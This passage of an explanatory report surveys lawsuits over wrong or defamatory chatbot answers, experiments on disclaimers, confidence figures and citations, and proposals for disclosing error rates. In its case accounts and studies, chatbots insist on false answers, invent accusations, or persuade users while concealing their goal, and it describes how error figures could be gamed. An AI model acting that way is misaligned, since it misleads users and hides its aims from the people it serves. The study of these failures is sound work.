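Like Listerine's customers, someone who heard in 2025 that a chatbot was like an expert in any field may go on trusting it long after the slogan has gone. But a correction would be harder to write for a chatbot. Listerine never prevented colds, so one sentence remained true for as long as the order lasted. A chatbot that was wrong about tax law in March may be right by September, and may have been right about chemistry all along. An accurate correction would have to name a subject, a version and a date, and the company would need to test the product again whenever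 it changed the model.

The FTC would also have to prove that a specific claim was deceptive and that consumers would still believe it after the advertiser withdrew it. This is feasible for a numerical claim such as Workado's but much harder for a comparison with a PhD.

Warner-Lambert didn't know who had bought its mouthwash, so it had to correct its claims through more advertising. A chatbot company can instead write to its subscribers or show them a message when they next open the app. The FTC's settlement with DoNotPay required the company to notify subscribers directly.

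## Private lawsuits over wrong answers and oversold features

Regulators can make a company correct its advertising, but this rarely compensates someone who acted on a wrong answer. A private lawsuit can compensate that person, and enough lawsuits could make unreliable answers expensive for companies. Companies could also learn from these lawsuits that they can keep a confident tone as long as they add a disclaimer.

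A claimant must prove different things in different kinds of case. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the company took reasonable care and, if it gave advice, whether the user reasonably relied on that advice. In a defamation case, the court considers how a reader would understand a false statement about someone else, who may never have used the chatbot. In a false advertising case, it considers whether a claim was likely to mislead customers into a decision such as a purchase.

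### Wrong advice and reasonable care

The best-known negligence case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares (discounts for people travelling after a death in the family). It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

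Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. The airline also said Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

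The decision does not establish whether a clear warning would have protected Air Canada. It mentions no notice about the chatbot's accuracy, and the airline relied on contract terms it never produced. The chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how it worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A Chinese developer that had displayed warnings won a lawsuit over inaccurate information from its general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025 a user asked the chatbot about applying to a university and received wrong information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was not. After the user showed it the university's own admissions information, the chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user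 sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the offer of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system has no legal capacity to make promises and the company had not used the chatbot to make one. The court then considered whether the company had been careless. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a newspaper account of the ruling, developers must block illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy, but they don't have to guarantee that every answer is right.

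The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and its chatbot retrieved documents to support its answers. The court found that these measures were reasonable care. The user also had no evidence of a missed chance to apply or any other loss.

A fixed notice may not be enough when a professional question involves someone's safety or property. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court said developers must also give explicit warnings at suitable moments in these cases. Services for healthcare or psychological counselling must meet higher technical standards.

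A judge from the Hangzhou court said in the newspaper that the public should treat current chatbots as aids to writing and finding information, not as a reliable "knowledge authority". This is sensible advice, but it leaves users to resist an impression that a company's advertising may have created. The published accounts of the case don't cover how the developer advertised its chatbot.

### False statements about other people

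In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, although he had not relied on the chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT generated a false accusation that Walters had embezzled money, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*.

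In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, finding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gave inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). It had also told him that it couldn't open the link he supplied and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

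Walters also lost for two reasons besides the warnings. As a public figure, he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that he could not. He also had no recoverable damages. Tedone describes the judge's three reasons as independent, so Walters would have lost even if ChatGPT had given no warnings.

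Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT’s alleged false output* reports that OpenAI's lawyers cited the warnings both as a reason for readers to doubt the statement and as evidence that the company had not been negligent. One inexpensive notice can therefore support two arguments in a company's defence. But the warnings did not end the case quickly. A filing in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) records that a federal judge and the state court had each refused to dismiss the case earlier.

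Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, so the ruling is a poor guide to cases in which someone believes a false accusation and acts on it. Few American rulings address such cases. In August 2025, for example, Meta settled a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its chatbot's statements.

German courts have been more willing to hold developers responsible. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact received public money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that Campact learned of the statement because the conversation was publicly visible. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must stop Grok from repeating the claim.

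A Munich court examined the value of warnings more closely in a case about Google's AI Overviews, decided on May 28 (LG München I, 2026). When someone entered the name of a publisher's online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

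Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed, because the overview organised and reworded the material and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to check a false statement doesn't excuse whoever made it, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline that readers see without reading the article.

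The court found no sign in the overview that it might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the benefit Google claimed for it. This reasoning makes it harder for a company to promote a feature as convenient and then blame users for not checking its answers.

The court prohibited most of the disputed statements and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publisher and its subsidiary had not asked for damages, and the court didn't need to find Google at fault to grant an injunction. The court did not decide whether a search company must check an overview before anyone complains, because the two companies had complained and Google had not checked. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

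### Chatbot answers and product features as advertising

In another German case, the court treated a chatbot's answer itself as misleading advertising. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, used a chatbot to answer questions on its website. When someone asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot said they were and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had that qualification. A consumer organisation sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026.

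Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using accurate text from the website, and that customers knew chatbots made mistakes. Mistral had made a similar argument about public awareness to Italy's competition authority, but that case ended without a ruling on it. The Hamm court rejected the argument. The court thought that many consumers trust computers more than people because they consider machines less prone to error, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

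The court cited no survey for its view of consumers, so the ruling is weak evidence of what people believe. But it shows that a company's commercial reason for using a chatbot can count against it in court. Aesthetify had to stop making the claims, pay €260 towards the cost of the consumer organisation's warning letter, and cover the costs of the case. The ruling was not final in June, and an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice was allowed, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

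Customers can also sue over advertisements for the AI product itself. In March 2025 iPhone buyers filed a proposed class action in California, alleging that Apple had sold phones by promoting Apple Intelligence features it had not delivered. The National Advertising Division also criticised the advertising. Because the lawsuit concerned undelivered features, even a large payment would mainly encourage Apple to be more careful about release dates.

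The same kind of lawsuit could still be useful against exaggerated claims of accuracy. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a survey shows that a false accuracy claim accounts for $2 of what subscribers are willing to pay. The overpayment comes to $24 million a year, and no subscriber has to identify a particular wrong answer, which avoids one of the main difficulties with credence goods. But the company's accuracy claim would have to be specific enough to test, and many consumer contracts require disputes to be brought individually through private arbitration.

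### Who made the statement and what the warning covered

The cases with the fullest information about warnings are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | Who ran the system | Warning or opportunity to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Airline | Link to the correct policy | Airline paid C$812.02 |
| Hangzhou | Developer | Notices on the welcome page, in the terms and in the chat | Claim dismissed |
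| Walters | Developer | General warnings, plus specific ones about the document | Claim dismissed |
| Munich | Developer and search company | Links, but no notice of unreliability found in the overview | Injunction; Google said it would appeal |
| Hamm | Cosmetic treatment business | Correct profiles elsewhere on the website | Injunction; appeal allowed |

The two defendants that had clearly warned users won, and the other three lost. But five cases from four countries aren't enough to isolate the effect of a warning. Walters and the Hangzhou user wanted money but could not prove a loss. Moffatt proved a loss, and the German claimants wanted injunctions, which did not require proof of loss. These differences could explain the results just as well as the warnings do.

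How specific the warning is also matters. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the document Riehl wanted summarised, which gave him a more direct reason to distrust the summary than a permanent notice would have. Users have little reason to follow a link to the correct information if the answer seems complete. Companies would be reading too much into *Walters* if they took it as proof that any disclaimer works.

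A business that puts a chatbot on its website has a weaker defense than the developer of a general chatbot, because it knows its own refund policy or its doctors' qualifications and can test the obvious questions. After the complaint, Aesthetify added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims, and the Hamm court saw this as evidence that the company could have done so earlier. The Hangzhou court accepted that a developer cannot check answers on every subject, but the Munich court held that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages the overview cited.

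DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their websites, that is, liable even if they took care. That goes slightly beyond *Moffatt*, in which the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. DLA Piper had found no similar American ruling by June. However, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

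### The cost of errors and the value of warnings

Even a company that always loses in court may pay for only a small part of the harm its chatbot causes, because customers who never discover an error can't sue over it. In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong answer that costs the customer $650, and one affected customer in 50 recovers the money. The average harm is 65 cents per conversation, but the company pays only 1.3 cents, plus legal costs. If an additional 10-cent check per conversation prevented every such error, customers would benefit, but the company would save money by leaving it out.

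Injunctions can be more effective because repeating a prohibited statement may lead to a large fine. But they usually cover particular statements, so Google could stop its overviews from calling one publisher a fraud without making them more reliable about anyone else.

Businesses that use chatbots may also bear costs that the developer caused. Aesthetify was responsible for its chatbot even though another firm had built it. These costs will put pressure on developers only if business customers demand more reliable models, negotiate compensation or switch suppliers.

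Warnings cost less than additional checking, so companies have a strong reason to add them first. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, observes that developers have won in Chinese courts when they could show prominent, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards, which gives companies a reason to invest in both. She advises companies to keep records of every version of their on-screen warnings. Such records can prove that a user had the chance to see a notice, but not that it made anyone more likely to check an answer.

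## Proposals for honest capability disclosure and tests of whether they work

Only an experiment can show whether a notice makes people check an answer. Researchers have tested fixed notices, targeted warnings, confidence figures and links to sources. Some of these are forms of capability disclosure, information about what a system does reliably, where it fails and how often. The notice under most chat boxes barely qualifies because it says only that failures happen.

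### Permanent notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one such notice on 186 medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses. The researchers then showed them an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing that the other diagnosis was correct. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

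These students rarely took ChatGPT's advice in the first place, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning either halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them.

A longer notice did better in a trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and photographs of two jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. One group saw a reminder after the advice to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Another saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third got an explanation without the final answer, which they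 had to infer.

The table covers the logic questions on which people's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighted words | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between justified and unjustified reliance, and only on the logic questions. The other two measures made people reject more wrong advice, but apparently more right advice too. Going by the table, highlighting would produce more good decisions only if at least 44% of the disputed advice was wrong, and the missing answer only if at least about 30% was. Both figures are rough because the drops in reliance on right advice were not statistically significant. But a good chatbot is wrong much less often than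 either threshold on everyday questions.

Participants also rated the highlighted advice less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, so a company that tracks user satisfaction has a reason to avoid highlighting.

Bo's participants typically finished in under ten minutes, but a regular user sees the same notice for months. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, though changing a warning's appearance slows this. Bo and colleagues accept that their reminder might lose its effect in the same way, and suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely.

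A disclaimer could even increase trust. One participant in a survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and therefore more believable. The survey found no significant effect from moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold. This is weak evidence, because the survey had only 52 respondents and they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even for a text that had none.

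Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Such warnings are also among the easiest measures for a company to adopt, which helps explain why Italy's competition authority obtained them so quickly.

### Warnings fitted to the answer

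After a lawyer submitted cases invented by ChatGPT to a court, Willison argued in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (May 2023) that the chatbot's standard warning was inadequate and proposed tips within the conversation instead. There is some evidence for making warnings more specific. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading where the AI system tended to fail.

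In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested specific warnings in everyday use. Their browser extension sends each ChatGPT answer to one of Anthropic's models, and each Claude answer to one of OpenAI's, to look for problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and flattery. A small coloured label then appears under the answer, and the user can click it for an explanation. In the first week, 45 people used their chatbots as usual while the extension checked the answers in secret. In the second week, they could see the labels.

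The extension flagged about 44% of answers. All but one of the participants agreed that it made them more aware of potential harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot in response to 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week and 10.8% when the labels were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures exclude checking on other websites, which participants reported doing slightly less with the labels. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged."

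That comfort is risky because the checking model also makes mistakes. On 100 conversations that the researchers had labelled, it agreed with them 75% of the time about whether a conversation contained any problem. A human checker agreed 71% of the time, so a large part of the disagreement was about what counts as a problem. The study also had no control group, so some of the changes may have been unrelated to the labels.

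Participants rated 80% of the warnings about overconfidence helpful. But a system that flags nearly half of all answers is close to a permanent notice, and it requires running a second model on every answer.

A simpler proposal is to give stronger warnings on riskier subjects, as Sharma and colleagues recommend for medicine. Blanchard and colleagues found no single experiment that compared people's scrutiny of high-risk and low-risk subjects, so this idea remains largely untested.

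### Confidence figures

Chatbots could also display how likely each answer is to be right. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displayed confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and resist incorrect ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, users who saw low confidence trusted the system less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. A careful doctor should react this way if the low confidence is accurate.

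*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust in AI but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and AI made together. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. Explaining the AI system's uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they reported relying on the system.

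A more basic objection is that the figures may be wrong, since chatbots tend to overstate their confidence. People can learn to correct for this. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) worked with AI systems that were overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when they were more likely to be wrong. Over repeated trials, they became more accurate with all three kinds.

This kind of learning requires people to find out which answers were wrong. Suppose a chatbot displays 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. A user who learns the truth about 50 of them will find about ten errors instead of the expected two or three, and can adjust. A user who learns the truth about only five has a one in three chance of finding no errors. For credence goods such as medical or legal advice, an inflated figure could mislead people indefinitely.

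*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* also cites a 2022 study in which exaggerating an AI system's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. A company could use this result to defend overconfidence. The exaggeration probably helped because people had been ignoring good advice. If so, it would do harm whenever the advice was bad.

### Sources and abstention

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), links to sources made people rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones, which few other measures seem to do. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

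Most people don't open the links, however. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but participants clicked on them only about 12% of the time. Participants were still highly satisfied with the answers. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summaries in 1% of visits.

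Citations can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them. A company therefore gains trust by adding citations and loses little if the cited pages don't support the answer. Citations are a safeguard only if someone checks a sample of them and publishes how many support the claims beside them.

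When no good source exists, a chatbot can abstain, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalising this. The main objection is commercial, since users dislike refusals. A chatbot could instead answer what it can and state which part has no source. Blanchard and colleagues report that telling users explicitly that no data exist has changed their behaviour, but they doubt that organisations would volunteer such statements.

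### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

The clearest success for disclosure comes from an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), which tested whether telling people that they are dealing with an AI system protects them from a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. The experiment ran in the week before August 2, 2026, when the EU AI Act's duty to give such a notice took effect.

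The study recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom and assigned each person one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale, discussed the proposal with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. One group saw no notice. A second saw an "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

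| Notice | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no meaningful difference, although nearly everyone in the second group remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. The quoted instructions gave people new information and halved the persuasive effect.

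This experiment was about intent, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test whether the card helped people tell true arguments from false ones. A notice that makes people resist persuasion could also make them resist good evidence. The researchers chose proposals on which people had been relatively easy to persuade, and they caution that the effect may weaken once people get used to such notices.

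The result does suggest that better warnings would tell people something they don't already know. If everybody knows that AI systems can hallucinate, as Mistral argued, a general warning resembles the AI label, while an error rate for the user's kind of question would be more like the card.

It also suggests why companies may not volunteer such information. People who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it.

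### Error rates by task

Advertisements and product pages could state how often a system is wrong on each kind of task and how the company measured this. People seem to pay attention to accuracy figures. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a study in which a model's stated overall accuracy influenced trust more than the confidence figure beside each prediction did.

To use a system well, people need to know when to accept its answers, and they can't learn this from its overall accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing its answers. If the system was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have done far better by accepting every answer.

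Suppose a company has doctors check 3,000 of its chatbot's answers to health questions, which could let it publish a more useful disclosure.

| Type of health question (invented figures) | Answers checked | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a condition or test is | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Doses and interactions of medicines | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| How urgently symptoms need care | 400 | 40 | 10% |
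| All health questions | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |

The company could truthfully advertise that 97% of its health answers contain no serious error. Someone who asks whether a swollen calf after a long flight can wait until Monday faces a risk more than three times as high as that figure suggests. A notice above the answer could give the relevant rate instead:

> This answer is about how urgently you need care. In our latest test, 10 in 100 answers to questions like this were seriously wrong, and most of those told people to wait when they needed care the same day. Doctors wrote the test questions and included every important detail. If you have left something out, this answer may be less reliable. If you are unsure, call a doctor or nurse today.

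This notice gives the error rate and the usual direction of the errors, which the average doesn't show either. The direction matters because an unnecessary trip to the doctor wastes an afternoon, but advice to ignore a blood clot can be fatal.

The sentence about the test questions matters because people using a model can do worse than the model does alone. The University of Oxford describes a study in which language models often gave people a mix of good and bad medical information that they struggled to tell apart. According to Blanchard and colleagues, members of the public who used leading models in this study identified the relevant condition and chose the right level of care less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. A company that tests its model only on complete questions written by experts could accurately report a level of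 performance that few customers would experience.

Measuring error rates by task is laborious. To estimate a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, a company has to check roughly 750 answers. Covering 20 subjects would mean checking 15,000 answers, which would take a professional 2,500 hours at ten minutes each. OpenAI or Google could easily afford that, but a small developer might not, and companies would need to update the figures with every new model.

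### How companies could game the figures

A company could improve its published error rate without improving its answers. If the company in the example added 3,000 more questions about what conditions and tests are, still with 1% errors, its overall rate would fall from 3% to 2%. Refusing every question about urgency would lower it to 1.9%. Publishing a separate error rate for each task would show that the added questions had not improved the answers, and publishing the share of questions the chatbot declined would reveal the refusals.

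If regulators counted only how many wrong answers carried a hedge, a company could score 100% by starting every answer with "I may be wrong". The measure also has to include how many right answers carry a hedge.

Companies can also choose which version to test. GPT-5's error rate more than doubled when it answered quickly, so a company that reported only results from the slower setting would mislead anyone using the faster one. To report an error rate honestly, a company has to state which model it tested, with what settings, and whether the model could search the web.

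Independent auditors could prevent much of this by writing the questions themselves, keeping them secret, and testing the product through an ordinary customer's account. But companies may object to the cost and to an outsider deciding what counts as a serious error, and an auditor that depends on their fees has a reason to be lenient. A company can also hide a bad result if it is allowed to withdraw before publication, as companies could in the Vals AI test.

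### The alternatives offered to the FTC

In their comments on the FTC's 2026 proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF opposed government judgments about which AI outputs are accurate but suggested several forms of factual disclosure. One is a mandatory model card, a short document that lists technical facts about a model in a standard format, like a nutrition label. They cite a similar proposal from Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so at least some investors seem to consider the idea affordable.

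*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which "model facts" labels helped clinicians judge how far to trust a system. But a label for trained staff using one medical tool is much easier to write than one for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject.

The groups also suggest making companies publish their system prompts, or standing instructions. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publishing the prompts would take little work, because the text already exists, and the persuasion experiment shows that instructions can be informative when people see the relevant part. But a system prompt would reveal little about overconfidence that comes from training, since a chatbot instructed to be honest about uncertainty can still be overconfident.

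Their third suggestion is to publish results on standard tests, but they think it is too early to make this compulsory. They cite a review of papers introducing such tests, which found that nearly all had weaknesses in at least one area, such as a vague definition of the ability being measured. For now, they would use test results mainly to back up claims that companies already make. Companies would not have to publish anything new, but this would do nothing about vague slogans.

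American free speech law limits all three ideas. The groups explain that courts are most likely to allow mandatory disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. An error rate might qualify if experts agreed on how to measure it, which is another reason to develop better tests before passing a law.

EPIC instead pointed the FTC to existing state laws, most of which require companies to tell people either how an AI tool will affect a decision or that content is AI-generated. The second kind of disclosure resembles the label that had no effect on persuasion, though it may still be useful where people can't otherwise tell that content is AI-generated.

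Two former FTC advisers, Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, want a large public information campaign about how generative AI works. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares their plan to the settlement with American tobacco companies, because money from lawsuits would pay for it. However, training did not fully protect even experts in a trial reported by NEJM Clinician. In the trial, 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

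### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford propose a much broader obligation in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They warn about "careless speech", meaning answers that seem plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may do little harm, but they expect the accumulated errors to degrade shared knowledge.

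"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) finds that European law imposes only limited duties to be truthful, mostly in particular sectors. It therefore proposes a legal duty for companies that provide language models, drawing on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. The duty would require companies to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

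Such a duty would apply even to a company that advertised nothing, so it could cover an overconfident tone that false advertising law misses. It could also apply to small harms to millions of people, none of whom has lost enough to sue.

The main objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite US Supreme Court rulings that a general interest in truthful discourse cannot by itself justify restricting speech. The proposal is easier to defend as a duty of care than as a guarantee of true answers. Scientists break their professional duties if they invent data or hide their doubts, but not simply by being wrong. A regulator could likewise ask whether a company had measured its model's errors, corrected those it knew about and disclosed the rest. Even a duty of care could encourage companies to make their models decline too many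 questions if the penalties for errors were heavy and nobody counted the useful answers users lost.

### What developers publish now

Leading developers already publish a lot about their models, but little of it is in a form that would help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer. Model cards have no standard format. A 2024 analysis of 32,000 cards, cited by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, found that most widely downloaded models had a card but that the cards varied in how informative they were.

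OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5 that came closer than most to the disclosure in the health example, but it averaged them over many subjects and put them in a technical document. It could instead show the error rate for the relevant subject beside the answer. A trial like Bo's could then test whether people used that figure to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice.
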